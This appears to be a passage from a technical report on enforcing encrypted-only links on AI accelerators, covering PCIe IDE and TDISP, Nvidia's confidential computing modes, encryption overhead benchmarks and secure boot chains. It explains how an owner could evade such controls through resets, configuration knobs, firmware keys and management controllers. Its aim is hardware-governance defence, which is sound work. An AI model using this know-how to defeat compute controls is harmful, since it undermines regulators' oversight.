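Suppose the guard sits between the host and the accelerator, and the host submits a kernel to run. The guard inspects the kernel, records the work and divides the code into PCIe packets. Each packet has a header with the destination address, which normally stays readable so that switches can route the packet. The guard adds the number of the encrypted stream and a marker, called the T bit, showing that the packet comes from a trusted environment. It then encrypts the packet's contents under the next nonce and computes the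 tag.

The accelerator's port first confirms that the link is open. It then looks up the stream's keys, recomputes the tag using its own counter, and decrypts the contents if the result matches the packet's tag. A second check determines whether the packet may reach the memory it addresses. Under the TDISP rules in Intel's guide, a packet reaches protected memory only if the device is running, the T bit is set, the packet arrived on the stream bound to that part of the device, and the address lies in the permitted range.

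The port should hold back a packet's contents until it has verified the tag. Waiting adds delay, so designers sometimes skip it. CXL, for example, has a containment mode, in which the receiver waits for the check, and a faster skid mode, in which it passes data on first and detects tampering slightly later. In skid mode, an accelerator could begin to act on a forged command. PCIe IDE also lets one tag cover several packets, in which case the accelerator would have to hold the whole group until it has verified the tag.

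When an accelerator writes a result to host memory, its port looks for a stream that matches the destination, then for a default stream, then for one that covers the whole link, according to Intel's summary of the PCIe IDE rules. If the port finds none, it sends the packet as plaintext. An encrypted-only accelerator has to drop the packet instead. When a stream exists, the port encrypts the result and adds a tag, and the guard verifies the tag, updates its records and forwards the result to the host. Outgoing traffic needs the same strictness as incoming traffic because a guard that counts operations attaches its count to results as they leave, and a plaintext result would carry no count.

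Accelerators also fetch a lot of data themselves by sending read requests to host memory. Under PCIe IDE, each reply must come back on the same stream and with the same T bit as its request. Graphcore's experimental chip keeps a table of outstanding requests that records which key each reply needs, so the host can't get plaintext accepted by labelling its reply as unencrypted.

TDISP allows some unencrypted traffic even while a device is running. It doesn't require protection for configuration requests, which set things like the device's addresses. A device may also declare some of its memory unprotected, which lets any packet read or write that memory whatever state the device is in. An encrypted-only accelerator could probably allow both, as long as it closes the link when a configuration change affects security. But it would have to keep the register that launches kernels in protected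 memory, because otherwise an unencrypted packet could write to that register, and encrypting everything else would achieve very little.

### When something fails

**If a tag doesn't match,** noise on the wire is an unlikely cause, because the PCIe layer below the encryption layer detects damaged packets and has them sent again. The accelerator can therefore treat a single mismatch as an attack or a hardware fault. It drops the packet, erases the keys, stops the arithmetic units and clears its memory, and the job has to restart from its last saved copy. The PCIe standards are about as strict, since one failed check makes the stream insecure and puts every part of the device that uses it into an error state. The device only has to stop working immediately. It doesn't have to raise an alarm because, as Intel points out, an attacker on the link could block or delay it.

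The guard should send replacement keys before the current ones expire, and PCIe IDE lets the two ends switch to them without stopping. If no replacement arrives by then, the link closes. The accelerator has to measure a key's life by its own clock or by counting packets, because the owner controls the host's clock. The supply of nonces is large, so expiry mainly limits how long a stolen session key is useful.

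Existing designs are least suitable when the accelerator resets. After a full reset, a TDISP device erases its keys and secrets and returns to the unlocked state, where plaintext works. This is enough to protect a customer's data, because nothing is left to steal, but it would let an owner remove the encrypted-only restriction by switching the machine off and on again. Every kind of reset, including one that affects only part of the chip, therefore has to lead back to restricted start-up.

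**The guard disappears.** If the owner unplugs the guard, no new work can get in and no results can get out. Work that is already in the accelerator's memory could continue, though, and several accelerators joined by NVLink could keep each other busy for a while. SPDM has a heartbeat for this purpose: the two sides exchange regular messages, and the session ends if none arrives for twice the agreed period. Intel makes the heartbeat optional, and the encrypted-only rule would make it compulsory. It needn't be fast. With a 30-second period, an H100 could work for up to a minute after losing its guard and perform at most

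60 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

about a billionth of the 10²⁶ in the revoked US reporting rule. When the host link closes, the accelerator should also close its links to other accelerators.

An encrypted-only accelerator should treat firmware updates much like failures. The PCIe standards let some devices update their firmware while a session stays open, and let the host forbid updates while the settings are locked. The accelerator should instead close the link before it installs an update, so that new firmware always begins in restricted start-up and has to authenticate the guard again.

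### ITX and GuardAIn

Two research designs come close to the behaviour the state machine describes, at least while running protected jobs. Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, added features called ITX to the GC200, an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. They assume that the host is hostile. A customer compiles and encrypts a model on a trusted machine elsewhere, and releases the keys only after checking a signed report from a security chip on the accelerator's board. That chip then switches the accelerator into a trusted mode and loads the keys into encryption circuits between the PCIe port and the cores. A small loader on each of the accelerator's 1,472 cores fetches that core's program in encrypted frames of up to a kilobyte. The circuits verify each frame separately, so the loader also checks the nonces against the ones it expects, to detect frames that the host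 has reordered or repeated.

Only a reset ends trusted mode, and the reset erases the keys and the memory. After a hard reset, a microcontroller on the board clears the memory before it turns the host link back on.

The ITX features take up less than 1% of the chip. Training a 110-layer image classifier took 1,123 seconds with ITX and 1,089 without, an increase of about 3%. A much smaller classifier took 58% longer to train with ITX, but nearly all of that overhead came from setting up and closing the session, and only 4% came from encryption during the run. These figures are encouraging for the host link, but they are weak evidence about large training runs, because the prototype used one accelerator at a reduced clock speed and did not encrypt the links between accelerators. Vaswani and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could physically tamper with the connection to the separate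 security chip, which is a serious weakness when the owner is the adversary. They propose moving the security functions onto the accelerator.

The GuardAIn design needs no new hardware. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei and ETH Zurich built it by changing the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A (*GUARDAIN*). The PCIe link stays unencrypted, but the model, data and results are encrypted before they cross it. The host copies the encrypted material into the accelerator's memory and sends a command to run it. The firmware then blocks the host's access to that memory, checks and decrypts the material, runs the job, encrypts the result and restores the host's access. The host still supplies the list of tasks in plaintext, so the firmware also checks tags that fix which programs run and in what order. Without this check, the host could add a task that copies the secret model into the output. With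 inputs of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the slowdown was 0.91% for a small language model and 0.028% for one with 8 billion parameters.

This suggests a looser version of the encrypted-only rule that might suit existing accelerators. The firmware could accept plaintext packets but refuse to run any program without a valid tag from the guard. The Ascend has general-purpose cores that can do the encryption, and other accelerators would need an equivalent. But the owner's commands would keep reaching the firmware throughout the job, so the firmware would have to check every one correctly. With an encrypted link, the port blocks most of that input.

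Neither design would stop an owner who wants to run a forbidden job. Both accept keys from whoever supplies the model and the data, and the owner could supply both. ITX also has a normal mode without any of these protections, and it returns to that mode after a failure. Even in trusted mode, its encryption circuits pass a packet through unchanged unless a flag in the header marks it for encryption. To make ITX follow the encrypted-only rule, Graphcore would have to build in a list of approved guards, remove the pass-through for working data and make the accelerator start in a restricted version of trusted mode. The encryption circuits on the host link could stay as they are, but a customer without a guard could no longer use the accelerator.

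## How do current accelerators encrypt their links, and who can turn it off?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can encrypt some of their links, but the owner chooses whether they do. Hopper, the H100's generation, introduced the first commercial confidential computing mode for GPUs, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the H100 from IBM and Ohio State University. Hopper GPUs can encrypt their traffic with the host, and Blackwell, the next generation, can also encrypt NVLink traffic. When the mode is off, both generations accept unencrypted traffic from any host.

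### Hopper: an encrypted host link and plaintext NVLink

Nvidia designed the mode for customers who rent GPUs in the cloud. These customers run confidential virtual machines, whose memory the server's processor encrypts so that the cloud company can't read it. The processor also keeps attached devices out of that memory, including the GPU that has to process the data in it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how a virtual machine and a GPU exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that anyone on the host can read. To send a batch of training data, the driver in the virtual machine encrypts it with AES-GCM and writes it to the buffer. The GPU's copy engines fetch the batch over PCIe, check its authentication tag and decrypt it into protected GPU memory. Results go back the same way. The data is therefore encrypted before it reaches the PCIe port, and the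 port handles ordinary packets. Blackwell GPUs can instead encrypt in the port, using PCIe IDE and TDISP, but only if the server's processor, firmware and driver all support it.

Commands travel over a separate encrypted channel. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a master secret, then derive different keys from it for commands and for memory transfers. The GPU also blocks most other access by disabling its debugging port and performance counters and letting the server's management controller read only basic health data.

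An H100 in this state nearly follows the encrypted-only rule on its host link. However, it does not restrict the link to an approved guard, so it would also accept a virtual machine that the owner had set up.

This mode allows only one GPU per virtual machine, with no traffic between GPUs, so it is no use for training a large model. For bigger jobs, Nvidia offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight Hopper GPUs in an air-cooled server, and the four NVLink switches that connect them, to a single virtual machine. The GPUs still exchange encrypted data with the host through bounce buffers. They send each other plaintext over NVLink, as Nvidia (2025) confirms in its release notes for the confidential computing software.

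Unencrypted NVLink traffic is probably acceptable to a tenant, because it stays inside one server that no other customer is using. But the owner can open the server, and there is no NVLink encryption to stop somebody from connecting other equipment. A governance scheme built on Protected PCIe would therefore have to treat the eight GPUs and their switches as one unit inside one enclosure.

Protected PCIe does suit an encrypted-only rule in one respect. The GPUs can't replace their keys during a session, so if they run out of nonces, transfers fail instead of continuing in plaintext, and the application crashes. Nvidia lists this as a known issue and advises customers to restart the virtual machine.

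The same release notes give minimum firmware versions for the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. So the chips that Nvidia exported to China already have the circuits for an encrypted host link, as do the H100s and H200s it sold elsewhere.

### Blackwell: encryption between GPUs

| Configuration | Host traffic | NVLink traffic | GPUs per protected virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
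| Hopper or Blackwell, mode off | Plaintext | Plaintext | None |
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | Encrypted | None | 1 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encrypted | Plaintext | 8 |
| Blackwell, single-GPU mode | Encrypted | None | 1 |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted | Up to 8 |

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described the multi-GPU mode shown in the last row, but that month's software release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. Nvidia called the limit temporary. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid report tests showing that the encryption was working by June 2026 on a server with eight B200 Blackwell GPUs. Their system still used bounce buffers for the host link because hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet available on it.

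Eight GPUs is a small group for frontier training. Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks use the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own Grace processor. In May 2026 Nvidia updated its administration script, *gpu-admin-tools* (2026), to reject attempts to enable confidential computing on these products, because they don't support it. The reason may be that confidential computing depends on protected virtual machines from an Intel or AMD processor. VentureBeat describes encryption across the whole NVLink fabric in the next generation, Vera Rubin, which would bring a full rack of 72 GPUs under one scheme.

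### Who sets the mode

Nvidia's software catalogue describes three settings for confidential computing. "On" enables all the protections, "devtools" keeps the encryption but allows profiling and debugging, and "off" leaves the GPU in its default mode.

In practice, the machine's administrator chooses the mode. Many data centres manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster. Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how a Kubernetes administrator can set the mode for the whole cluster or for a single server. Nvidia's management software turns the mode on by default, so a cluster that uses it may encrypt without anyone having asked, but the administrator can change this too. For servers managed individually, Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* describes how the host's administrator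 switches each GPU's mode with Nvidia's script.

Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 can keep its mode setting in a rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU, and that a change takes effect at the next reset. Their threat model assumes that a hostile host can reach the GPU's configuration through software or the management controller. Such a host can also load other firmware or unplug the GPU. The tenant's defence is to check the mode by attestation before handing over any data, and Google Cloud gives customers steps for confirming that the mode is on.

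With the mode fully on, the driver also refuses work until somebody marks the GPU as ready. The tenant should do this only after verifying the GPU, but Nvidia lets users set the mark by hand, and Google Cloud tells them to set it after every reboot. The refusal helps a tenant who might otherwise forget the check, but an owner who wants the GPU to start work can set the mark.

### Product Reconfiguration Control

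An interface called Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC) includes the device settings, or knobs, for confidential computing mode and NVLink configuration. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each knob has an identification number, an active value that applies until the GPU next starts up, and a persistent value that takes effect from the next start-up. The persistent value is stored in the InfoROM, which holds configuration data on the GPU's board. To read a knob, the driver sends the GPU's security processor a message with the knob's number and a flag for the active or persistent value, and receives a 16-bit reply. The open-source Linux driver does this early in start-up to check whether the GPU should be divided among several virtual machines.

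Changing the persistent value does not affect a running job, which helps a tenant. The operator has to restart the GPU to apply the change, and Nertney and Mandakolathur note that a reset destroys the session keys. But an owner who has no tenant can restart the machine at any time.

The Linux kernel documentation doesn't specify who may write a knob, but Nvidia's administration script provides some evidence. Its May 2026 version added an option to write a value directly to a knob. The release notes also mention knob changes that the script makes only on Hopper when it enables confidential computing. So on Hopper, at least, administrators who used the script to enable confidential computing were already changing some of these knobs, perhaps without knowing it.

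Some access control also exists. Management controllers run software for configuring GPUs, and raghulr's *Adding fixes to correctly update PRCKnob over DOE* fixes a permissions bug in one such program. The program keeps separate permissions for changes by the host and changes over a second channel called DOE, probably the PCIe mailbox that also carries key-exchange messages. It therefore looks possible to stop the host from changing a knob. But the management controller, which also belongs to the owner, appears to be able to set those permissions.

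It is unclear whether Nvidia requires a signed authorisation to change any of these settings. If it does for the confidential computing mode, its public script must already provide the authorisation, because administrators switch the mode without further help. Asad and Grunseid set the mode themselves through one of the GPU's registers. They ran their jobs on all eight GPUs with encryption on, then with it off.

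### A tenant's protection is not a limit on the owner

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode is meant to prevent the host from reading or altering the tenant's code and data, and to prevent anyone from stealing them by tapping a bus. They leave denial of service out of scope because whoever runs the building can always cut the power.

Under this threat model, turning the encryption off amounts to a denial of service, and the tenant loses only some time. An owner running their own work loses nothing by turning it off, so a governance rule has to hold even when the owner tries to disable it. Nvidia had no reason to build that protection into a product for tenants.

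The threat model also leaves out sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues mention opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside, which is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That difficulty and risk may be enough to protect one tenant's data for the length of a job, but an owner with thousands of GPUs can afford to ruin a few dozen while learning how to do it.

Nvidia could probably turn much of the existing mode into a restriction. It would have to make the setting permanent, or require its own signature to change it, and have the GPU accept only an approved guard as its peer. The owner would then have to live with the mode's side effects on every job:

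- The server needs an Intel or AMD processor that supports confidential virtual machines.
- Engineers lose the performance counters they use to speed up training code, unless they switch to devtools mode, which would itself need a rule about who may use it.
- Nvidia lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible. This is the feature that lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, and large training runs normally depend on something like it.
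- On Hopper, an owner who wants NVLink has to accept plaintext on it.

### What the encryption costs

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared how much encryption slows work on CPUs and GPUs. The CPU tests ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel processors, with and without Intel's two systems for protecting a program's memory. On one processor, the system that protects a whole virtual machine added an overhead of 5.5% to 10.7%. An unprotected virtual machine added 1.8% to 5.4%, so a good part of the overhead came from running in a virtual machine rather than from encryption.

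Spreading the model over two processors raised the overhead to between 12% and 24%, both because the processors encrypt everything that passes between them and because the protection software handled memory placement badly. On H100s, confidential computing reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, and by less for larger batches and longer inputs.

Asad and Grunseid provide the more relevant figures for links between accelerators. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they publish enough detail for others to check their figures. On one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s, they ran each job twice using the same disks and GPUs, once with both the GPU's confidential computing mode and Intel's virtual machine protection turned on, and once with both off. The differences therefore include any overhead from Intel's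 protection.

| Job | Cost of encryption |
|---|---|
| Generating text on 1 GPU, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Generating text on 1 GPU, adapted software | 1.2% less (median), 6.5% less (worst case) |
| Generating long answers on 8 GPUs | About 3% less throughput |
| Generating short answers on 8 GPUs | 14% less throughput |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 8 GPUs | 11% more time per step |
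| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on 8 GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

The large loss in the first row comes mainly from waiting. After a language model produces a token, the host normally copies it back while the GPU starts on the next one. With encryption on, the software has to wait for each of these small copies to finish, and the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all the loss. The two single-GPU rows aren't directly comparable, because the first used a model with 8 billion parameters and the second a model with 72 billion, which takes longer per token, so a fixed delay matters less. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the change itself cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, which matches the speed without encryption.

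Encryption also slows kernel launches, because each launch command crosses the encrypted channel. The time per launch rose from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Encryption made a simulated step with about 181 launches take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled all the launches into one command, the step took only 4% longer.

Encryption slows NVLink even with better software. Direct copies between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth. In the operation that adds up partial results from several GPUs, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a loss of 16%, although the paper's table lists 10%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to this kind of traffic. Their headline range for that slowdown, 10% to 13%, leaves out the 8-bit run, which slowed the most because its arithmetic takes less time and communication therefore makes up more of each step.

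Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if it has high-level backing. Well-tuned text generation mostly stays within 5%. Training in 16-bit numbers would need the high-level backing, and the 8-bit run exceeds even the 20% threshold. If the 13% figure also held for 16,000 H100s, the owner would need about 2,100 more to finish in the same time, at a cost of about $62 million.

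These slowdowns look much worse than Petrie and Aarne's estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power. But the estimate covers only the arithmetic that encryption needs, while the benchmark found lost bandwidth and added delay, with almost no effect on computation itself. For small writes from one GPU to another, the delay rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The 3% may well be about right for the arithmetic, but it doesn't predict how long a training run will take.

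The gap between estimate and measurement is wider for PCIe. Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for this link uses the memory's bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second, but their result of 0.5% is consistent with PCIe's 128. In the benchmark, PCIe was far slower than NVLink because the driver encrypts in software on the server's processor, using about one core for each GPU. Transfers ran at roughly 10 gigabytes a second, and spreading the copies over 16 threads slowed transfers to the GPU to 5.4. In another test, encryption reduced transfers to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes a second. At those rates, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 takes 52 seconds instead of 4, which hardly matters if the model then stays in memory for days.

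The slowdown matters more when a job spans several servers. Because the mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, a partial result has to travel from the GPU to its host, across the network to the other host, and then to the second GPU, with the slow encrypted PCIe path at both ends. In the benchmark, that path carried only about a tenth of what a high-end network card can handle. Asad and Grunseid tested only a single server, so their training figures can't be extrapolated to a run on thousands of accelerators, where the penalty could be considerably larger. They expect TDISP to remove the detour through the hosts once both the GPU and the network card support it. A guard processor with its own encryption circuits would take over the server processor's share of the encryption, but the GPU's port would still have to encrypt at full speed.

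## How does an accelerator make sure that it runs only signed firmware?

Firmware sets up the encryption on an Nvidia GPU's links and controls whether the GPU works without it. An encrypted-only rule would be useless if the owner could load firmware that left the rule out. Manufacturers try to prevent this with secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature on the next stage and runs it only if the signature is valid.

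Nothing checks the first code an accelerator runs, so that code must be impossible to change. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find flaws in such systems, describes the usual design. The chip starts by running code in read-only memory (ROM). This code checks the signature on the next stage with a public key that the maker has stored in the ROM, fuses or other write-once memory. This fixed hardware and code is called the root of trust.

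According to *FAARM* (2025), the controller inside Arm's Mali GPUs loads firmware from the host without checking its signature, so an attacker who controls the host's privileged software can load any firmware. The paper proposes adding a check to the most privileged software on the host's processor. This is reasonable for a Mali GPU, which shares a chip with that processor. But a data-centre accelerator has to check its own firmware, because its owner could move it to a server without the check.

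### The boot chain on Hopper and Blackwell

The Linux kernel documentation and Gu and colleagues describe most of the chain on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. An Nvidia engineer supplied the earliest steps in a forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

1. Some boards carry an external root-of-trust chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which starts before the GPU. It reads the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor from flash memory on the board and checks it.
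2. The Foundation Security Processor starts from its own ROM, checks the same firmware again and runs it, without any help from the host.
3. The host's driver places two more firmware images in ordinary host memory and sends the security processor the start-up message for the smaller one. The message includes a SHA-384 hash (48 bytes), a 3,072-bit RSA public key (384 bytes) and a signature.
4. The security processor copies the small image, checks its signature and starts it. Gu and colleagues call this image the "first mutable code", because it is the first code for the GPU System Processor that Nvidia can replace.
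5. The small image copies the large one, which is the GPU System Processor's main firmware, into GPU memory. It then checks the large image and starts it.

In steps 4 and 5, the GPU copies each image before checking it, and an encrypted-only accelerator would have to do the same. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

The driver is open-source, and an owner can rewrite it. A rewritten driver could send the wrong file or no message at all, but then the GPU wouldn't start. The driver has some influence over the later steps, because it calculates how much memory the main firmware needs and passes the figures to the first mutable code, which uses them when it sets memory aside.

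Blackwell follows the same sequence with small differences. Hubbard (2025), one of the developers of the Linux driver, confirmed on the kernel mailing list that Blackwell uses a newer version of the message and a different signature size. The driver's source code (Linux kernel, 2026) treats 384 bytes as the maximum length of the public key, so "RSA-3K" may not be accurate for every chip. Gu and colleagues also found signs in the driver that, on Blackwell, a security controller called SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor.

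### The longer chain on Ampere

Ampere, the generation before Hopper, has no Foundation Security Processor. Its chain runs through several small controllers that Nvidia calls Falcons. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three security levels for Falcon code. Heavy-secure code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the controller's boot ROM checks its signature. Light-secure and non-secure code have fewer privileges, and only a Falcon already running heavy-secure code can normally load them.

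The chain starts with a heavy-secure program called FWSEC, stored with the GPU's start-up firmware on the board. After a reset, FWSEC checks and loads the firmware of other controllers, including the power controller, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. When the driver loads, it runs FWSEC again on the GPU System Processor to set aside a protected region of memory for power-management data. The driver then loads another heavy-secure program, the Booter, into SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM checks the Booter, which checks the GPU System Processor's main firmware and starts it as light-secure code. Zhi Wang, who wrote the documentation on the newer chain, confirmed this order in a mailing-list exchange with Courbot (2026), another kernel developer.

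SEC2 still lacks the software it needs for normal operation. That software is light-secure, so the driver can't load it. The GPU System Processor's main firmware can't load it either, because that firmware is also only light-secure. The GPU System Processor therefore has to interrupt its main firmware, run heavy-secure code that loads SEC2's software, and then resume the main firmware.

The Ampere driver has much more to coordinate than the Hopper driver, but it can't control which firmware runs, because every handover includes a signature check. The main disadvantage of this design is that several programs have nearly unlimited access to the chip, and a flaw in any of them could defeat a rule about the links. Hopper's chain looks easier to audit, but the kernel documentation describes it mostly from the driver's side, and some of the work may have moved into the security processor, where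 outsiders can't see it.

### Why a key in the message is not enough

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, a 2023 Nvidia article, says the company began checking firmware with its Volta generation, which used AES for authentication. With AES, the same secret key creates and checks the firmware's authentication tag, so an attacker who extracted the key from a chip could create valid tags for their own firmware. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the chip can check them without holding a secret key.

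An RSA public key is essentially a very large number n, used with a small exponent e that is often the same for everyone. A signature s is valid for a firmware image F if

sᵉ mod n = P(H(F)),

where H is the hash function and P pads the hash to the length of n. Finding such an s for a given n requires the matching private key. But on Hopper and Blackwell, n arrives in the driver's message, and the driver reads it from the firmware file itself. An owner could generate a new key pair in seconds, sign altered firmware with it and send the new n along with the file. The equation would hold, and it would prove only that the person who supplied the key had also signed the file.

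The chip therefore needs a second check against a value V that the owner can't change:

H(n) = V

To pass both checks, the owner would need either Nvidia's private key or another usable key with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find. Because the chip compares the hashes, the key can safely arrive in the message. Storing the 48-byte hash instead of the 384-byte key also saves space on the chip.

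Intel documents a similar arrangement for PCs, called Boot Guard. The computer's hardware contains a fused hash of a key manifest, a file that determines which key may sign the next part of the chain. According to slides from RSAC (2025), a security conference, nobody can change the fused hash, so if the private keys leak, existing machines stay vulnerable for years.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how it ties the supplied key to the chip. The kernel documentation mentions only a check against "the provided public key and hash". Nertney and Mandakolathur state that only Nvidia-signed firmware can run, which would be false if the GPU accepted any key. They also mention a key fused onto the GPU, but in connection with the GPU's identity. Nvidia's 2023 article describes that key as a private key unique to each H100, so the GPU can't use it to check the signature on a firmware file that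 Nvidia distributes to all its customers.

V could be in the security processor's ROM, in fuses, or in the security processor's firmware, which the ROM checks before the message arrives. If V is in ROM or fuses, it probably lasts as long as the chip. If it is in the firmware, Nvidia could replace it with a signed update, which would help after a leak but would also let Nvidia give someone else the power to sign. An outside body that relied on the encrypted-only rule would want to know where V is stored.

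### Which controllers could affect the rule

A modern GPU contains many controllers besides the ones in its boot chain. The abstract of NVIDIA's 2025 talk *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* reports 10 to 40 RISC-V cores in each of the company's chipsets. The table covers only the controllers most likely to matter on a Hopper or Blackwell server.

| Controller | Who signs its firmware | Can it change link settings? |
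|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor | Nvidia | Yes, it handles changes to the encryption mode and the NVLink configuration |
| GPU System Processor | Nvidia | It agrees the encryption keys; whether it can override the mode is undocumented |
| SEC2 | Nvidia, but how the GPU checks and starts it is only partly documented | Probably, because it may be what switches the encryption mode on |
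| Power controller | Presumably Nvidia; undocumented for Hopper and Blackwell | Undocumented |
| External root-of-trust chip | Undocumented | No direct control documented, but it manages updates to the board's flash memory |
| Board management controller | Usually the maker of the server or motherboard | Yes, it can request a change of encryption mode |

For SEC2 and the power controller, the table relies on Nertney and Mandakolathur's general statement that the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia.

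SEC2's role is unclear. Nvidia's patents describe it as the controller that sets up protected memory, switches confidential computing on and produces attestation reports. Gu and colleagues note that an Nvidia talk attributed at least the last two tasks to the Foundation Security Processor. They see no security difference, since a tenant has to trust both controllers anyway. For an encrypted-only rule, however, the division of tasks affects how much an auditor has to examine. SEC2 already had a central role on Ampere. An ACM Queue article by Nvidia engineers describes a partial confidential mode in which only SEC2 could both read protected memory and write outside it, and it had to encrypt whatever it wrote there.

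The power controller seems to have little to do with links, but it may still have access to their settings. On Ampere, any controller that runs heavy-secure code can reach nearly the whole chip. Each Falcon has a unit that restricts which external memory it can read and write. In its talk, Nvidia mentions similar hardware and a "separation kernel", presumably software that isolates programs from each other. These restrictions could keep the power controller from accessing the link settings, but an auditor would need to see how Nvidia configures them.

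In the forum thread, the Nvidia engineer calls the external chip the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first and controls the flash memory. When the owner is the adversary, the ROM inside the GPU probably matters more, because the owner can remove or replace a chip on the board, but the GPU's security processor will still check its own firmware.

The board management controller is the weakest of the six for this purpose, because the owner administers it and Nvidia usually doesn't sign the controller's firmware. The slides *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) show that this controller can select the encryption mode, just as the host can. Secure boot doesn't prevent this, because the GPU is still running firmware that Nvidia signed, and that firmware carries out the owner's request. An encrypted-only rule therefore also needs signed firmware that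 refuses requests to turn encryption off, whether they come from the host or the management controller.

Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make an accelerator's components, many of which have their own firmware. They see this as an opportunity, because a governance feature might not need the accelerator designer's help. But firmware on other components can't enforce the encrypted-only rule if the accelerator's own port still accepts plaintext. On an Nvidia GPU, only firmware that Nvidia signs could make the GPU refuse unencrypted host traffic.

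### Refusing bad firmware and recording it

Secure boot refuses to run firmware without a valid signature. A different mechanism, measured boot, runs the firmware but keeps a record of it. As *Mjolnir* explains, each stage hashes the next one before starting it. The chip can also use the hash to derive keys:

K = KDF(S, H(F))

A chip can derive a key from a secret fused into it and a hash of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the key. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 derives the key that signs its attestation reports by mixing a fused secret with measurements of the firmware. Altered firmware would get a different key, so it couldn't sign reports as the original.

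If an accelerator had measured boot but no secure boot, its owner could load firmware without the encrypted-only rule. A guard that checked the measurements would refuse to send work to this accelerator, but that wouldn't stop the owner, who changed the firmware in order to use the accelerator without the guard. An inspector who later demanded an attestation report might discover the change, unless the owner had reloaded the original firmware by then.

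The encrypted-only rule therefore needs secure boot. Measured boot is still useful because a valid signature doesn't show which firmware version is running or how it is configured. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that the H100's measurements include the state of its security fuses, including those that control debugging, and the state of the firewall on its PCIe link. A guard could refuse to pair with a GPU whose debugging port was open, even if all its firmware was genuine.

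According to an Nvidia article, the company's GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta generation, but they couldn't report which firmware they had loaded until Hopper introduced measured boot. The generations in between, Turing and Ampere, added firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, such as voltage disturbances that can make a device skip a signature check. The article doesn't explain how the countermeasures work. Those generations also added firmware encryption, which makes it harder for attackers to study the code, and for anyone else to confirm that it refuses unencrypted links.

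### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Two open-source projects publish designs for roots of trust, including details that Nvidia leaves unexplained. One of them, OpenTitan, designed Earl Grey, a separate security chip. According to *Mjolnir*, its ROM checks the first replaceable firmware stage, called ROM_EXT, against public keys in write-once memory. These keys belong to the "Silicon Creator", the party responsible for the chip itself, and serve as the fixed value that is missing from Nvidia's public account.

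OpenTitan also separates the silicon creator from the device's owner, whose own code runs after ROM_EXT. The owner's code can't replace ROM_EXT with something unsigned, but it can send ROM_EXT requests to change which copy of the firmware starts next, the minimum firmware version, or who the owner is. An accelerator's encrypted-only rule would have to be in the creator's layer, which would have to reject any owner request that weakened the rule. The data-centre operator could still control everything above that layer. A regulator might want some control over the other requests too, especially those that change the minimum version.

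Caliptra is a root-of-trust block that designers build into a larger chip, so it is closer to Nvidia's Foundation Security Processor. Version 2.0 added a second controller, the Manufacturer Control Unit. The unit's ROM starts the interface for recovering damaged firmware, and its firmware receives updates for the rest of the chip. This makes updates easier to manage, but an accelerator maker who adopted the design would have to add the unit to the map, because a flaw in it could affect how new firmware reaches the parts that control the links.

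A related project, OpenPRoT, provides open-source firmware for chips that check a server's other components before letting them start, much as the external chip does for an Nvidia GPU. A server maker could use such a chip to hold the board management controller in reset until its firmware passed a check. This would help protect the operator from intruders, but it would restrict the operator less, because the operator can open the server and rewire the board.

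Outsiders can search open code for bugs, as *Mjolnir* does with AI agents. By contrast, Gu and colleagues had to intercept communication between the driver and the closed controllers in Nvidia's GPUs, then compare the results with patents, to infer what the controllers do. A published design can still have flaws, and a buyer still has to confirm that the finished chip matches the published files.

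### Signed firmware in the SL5 draft standard

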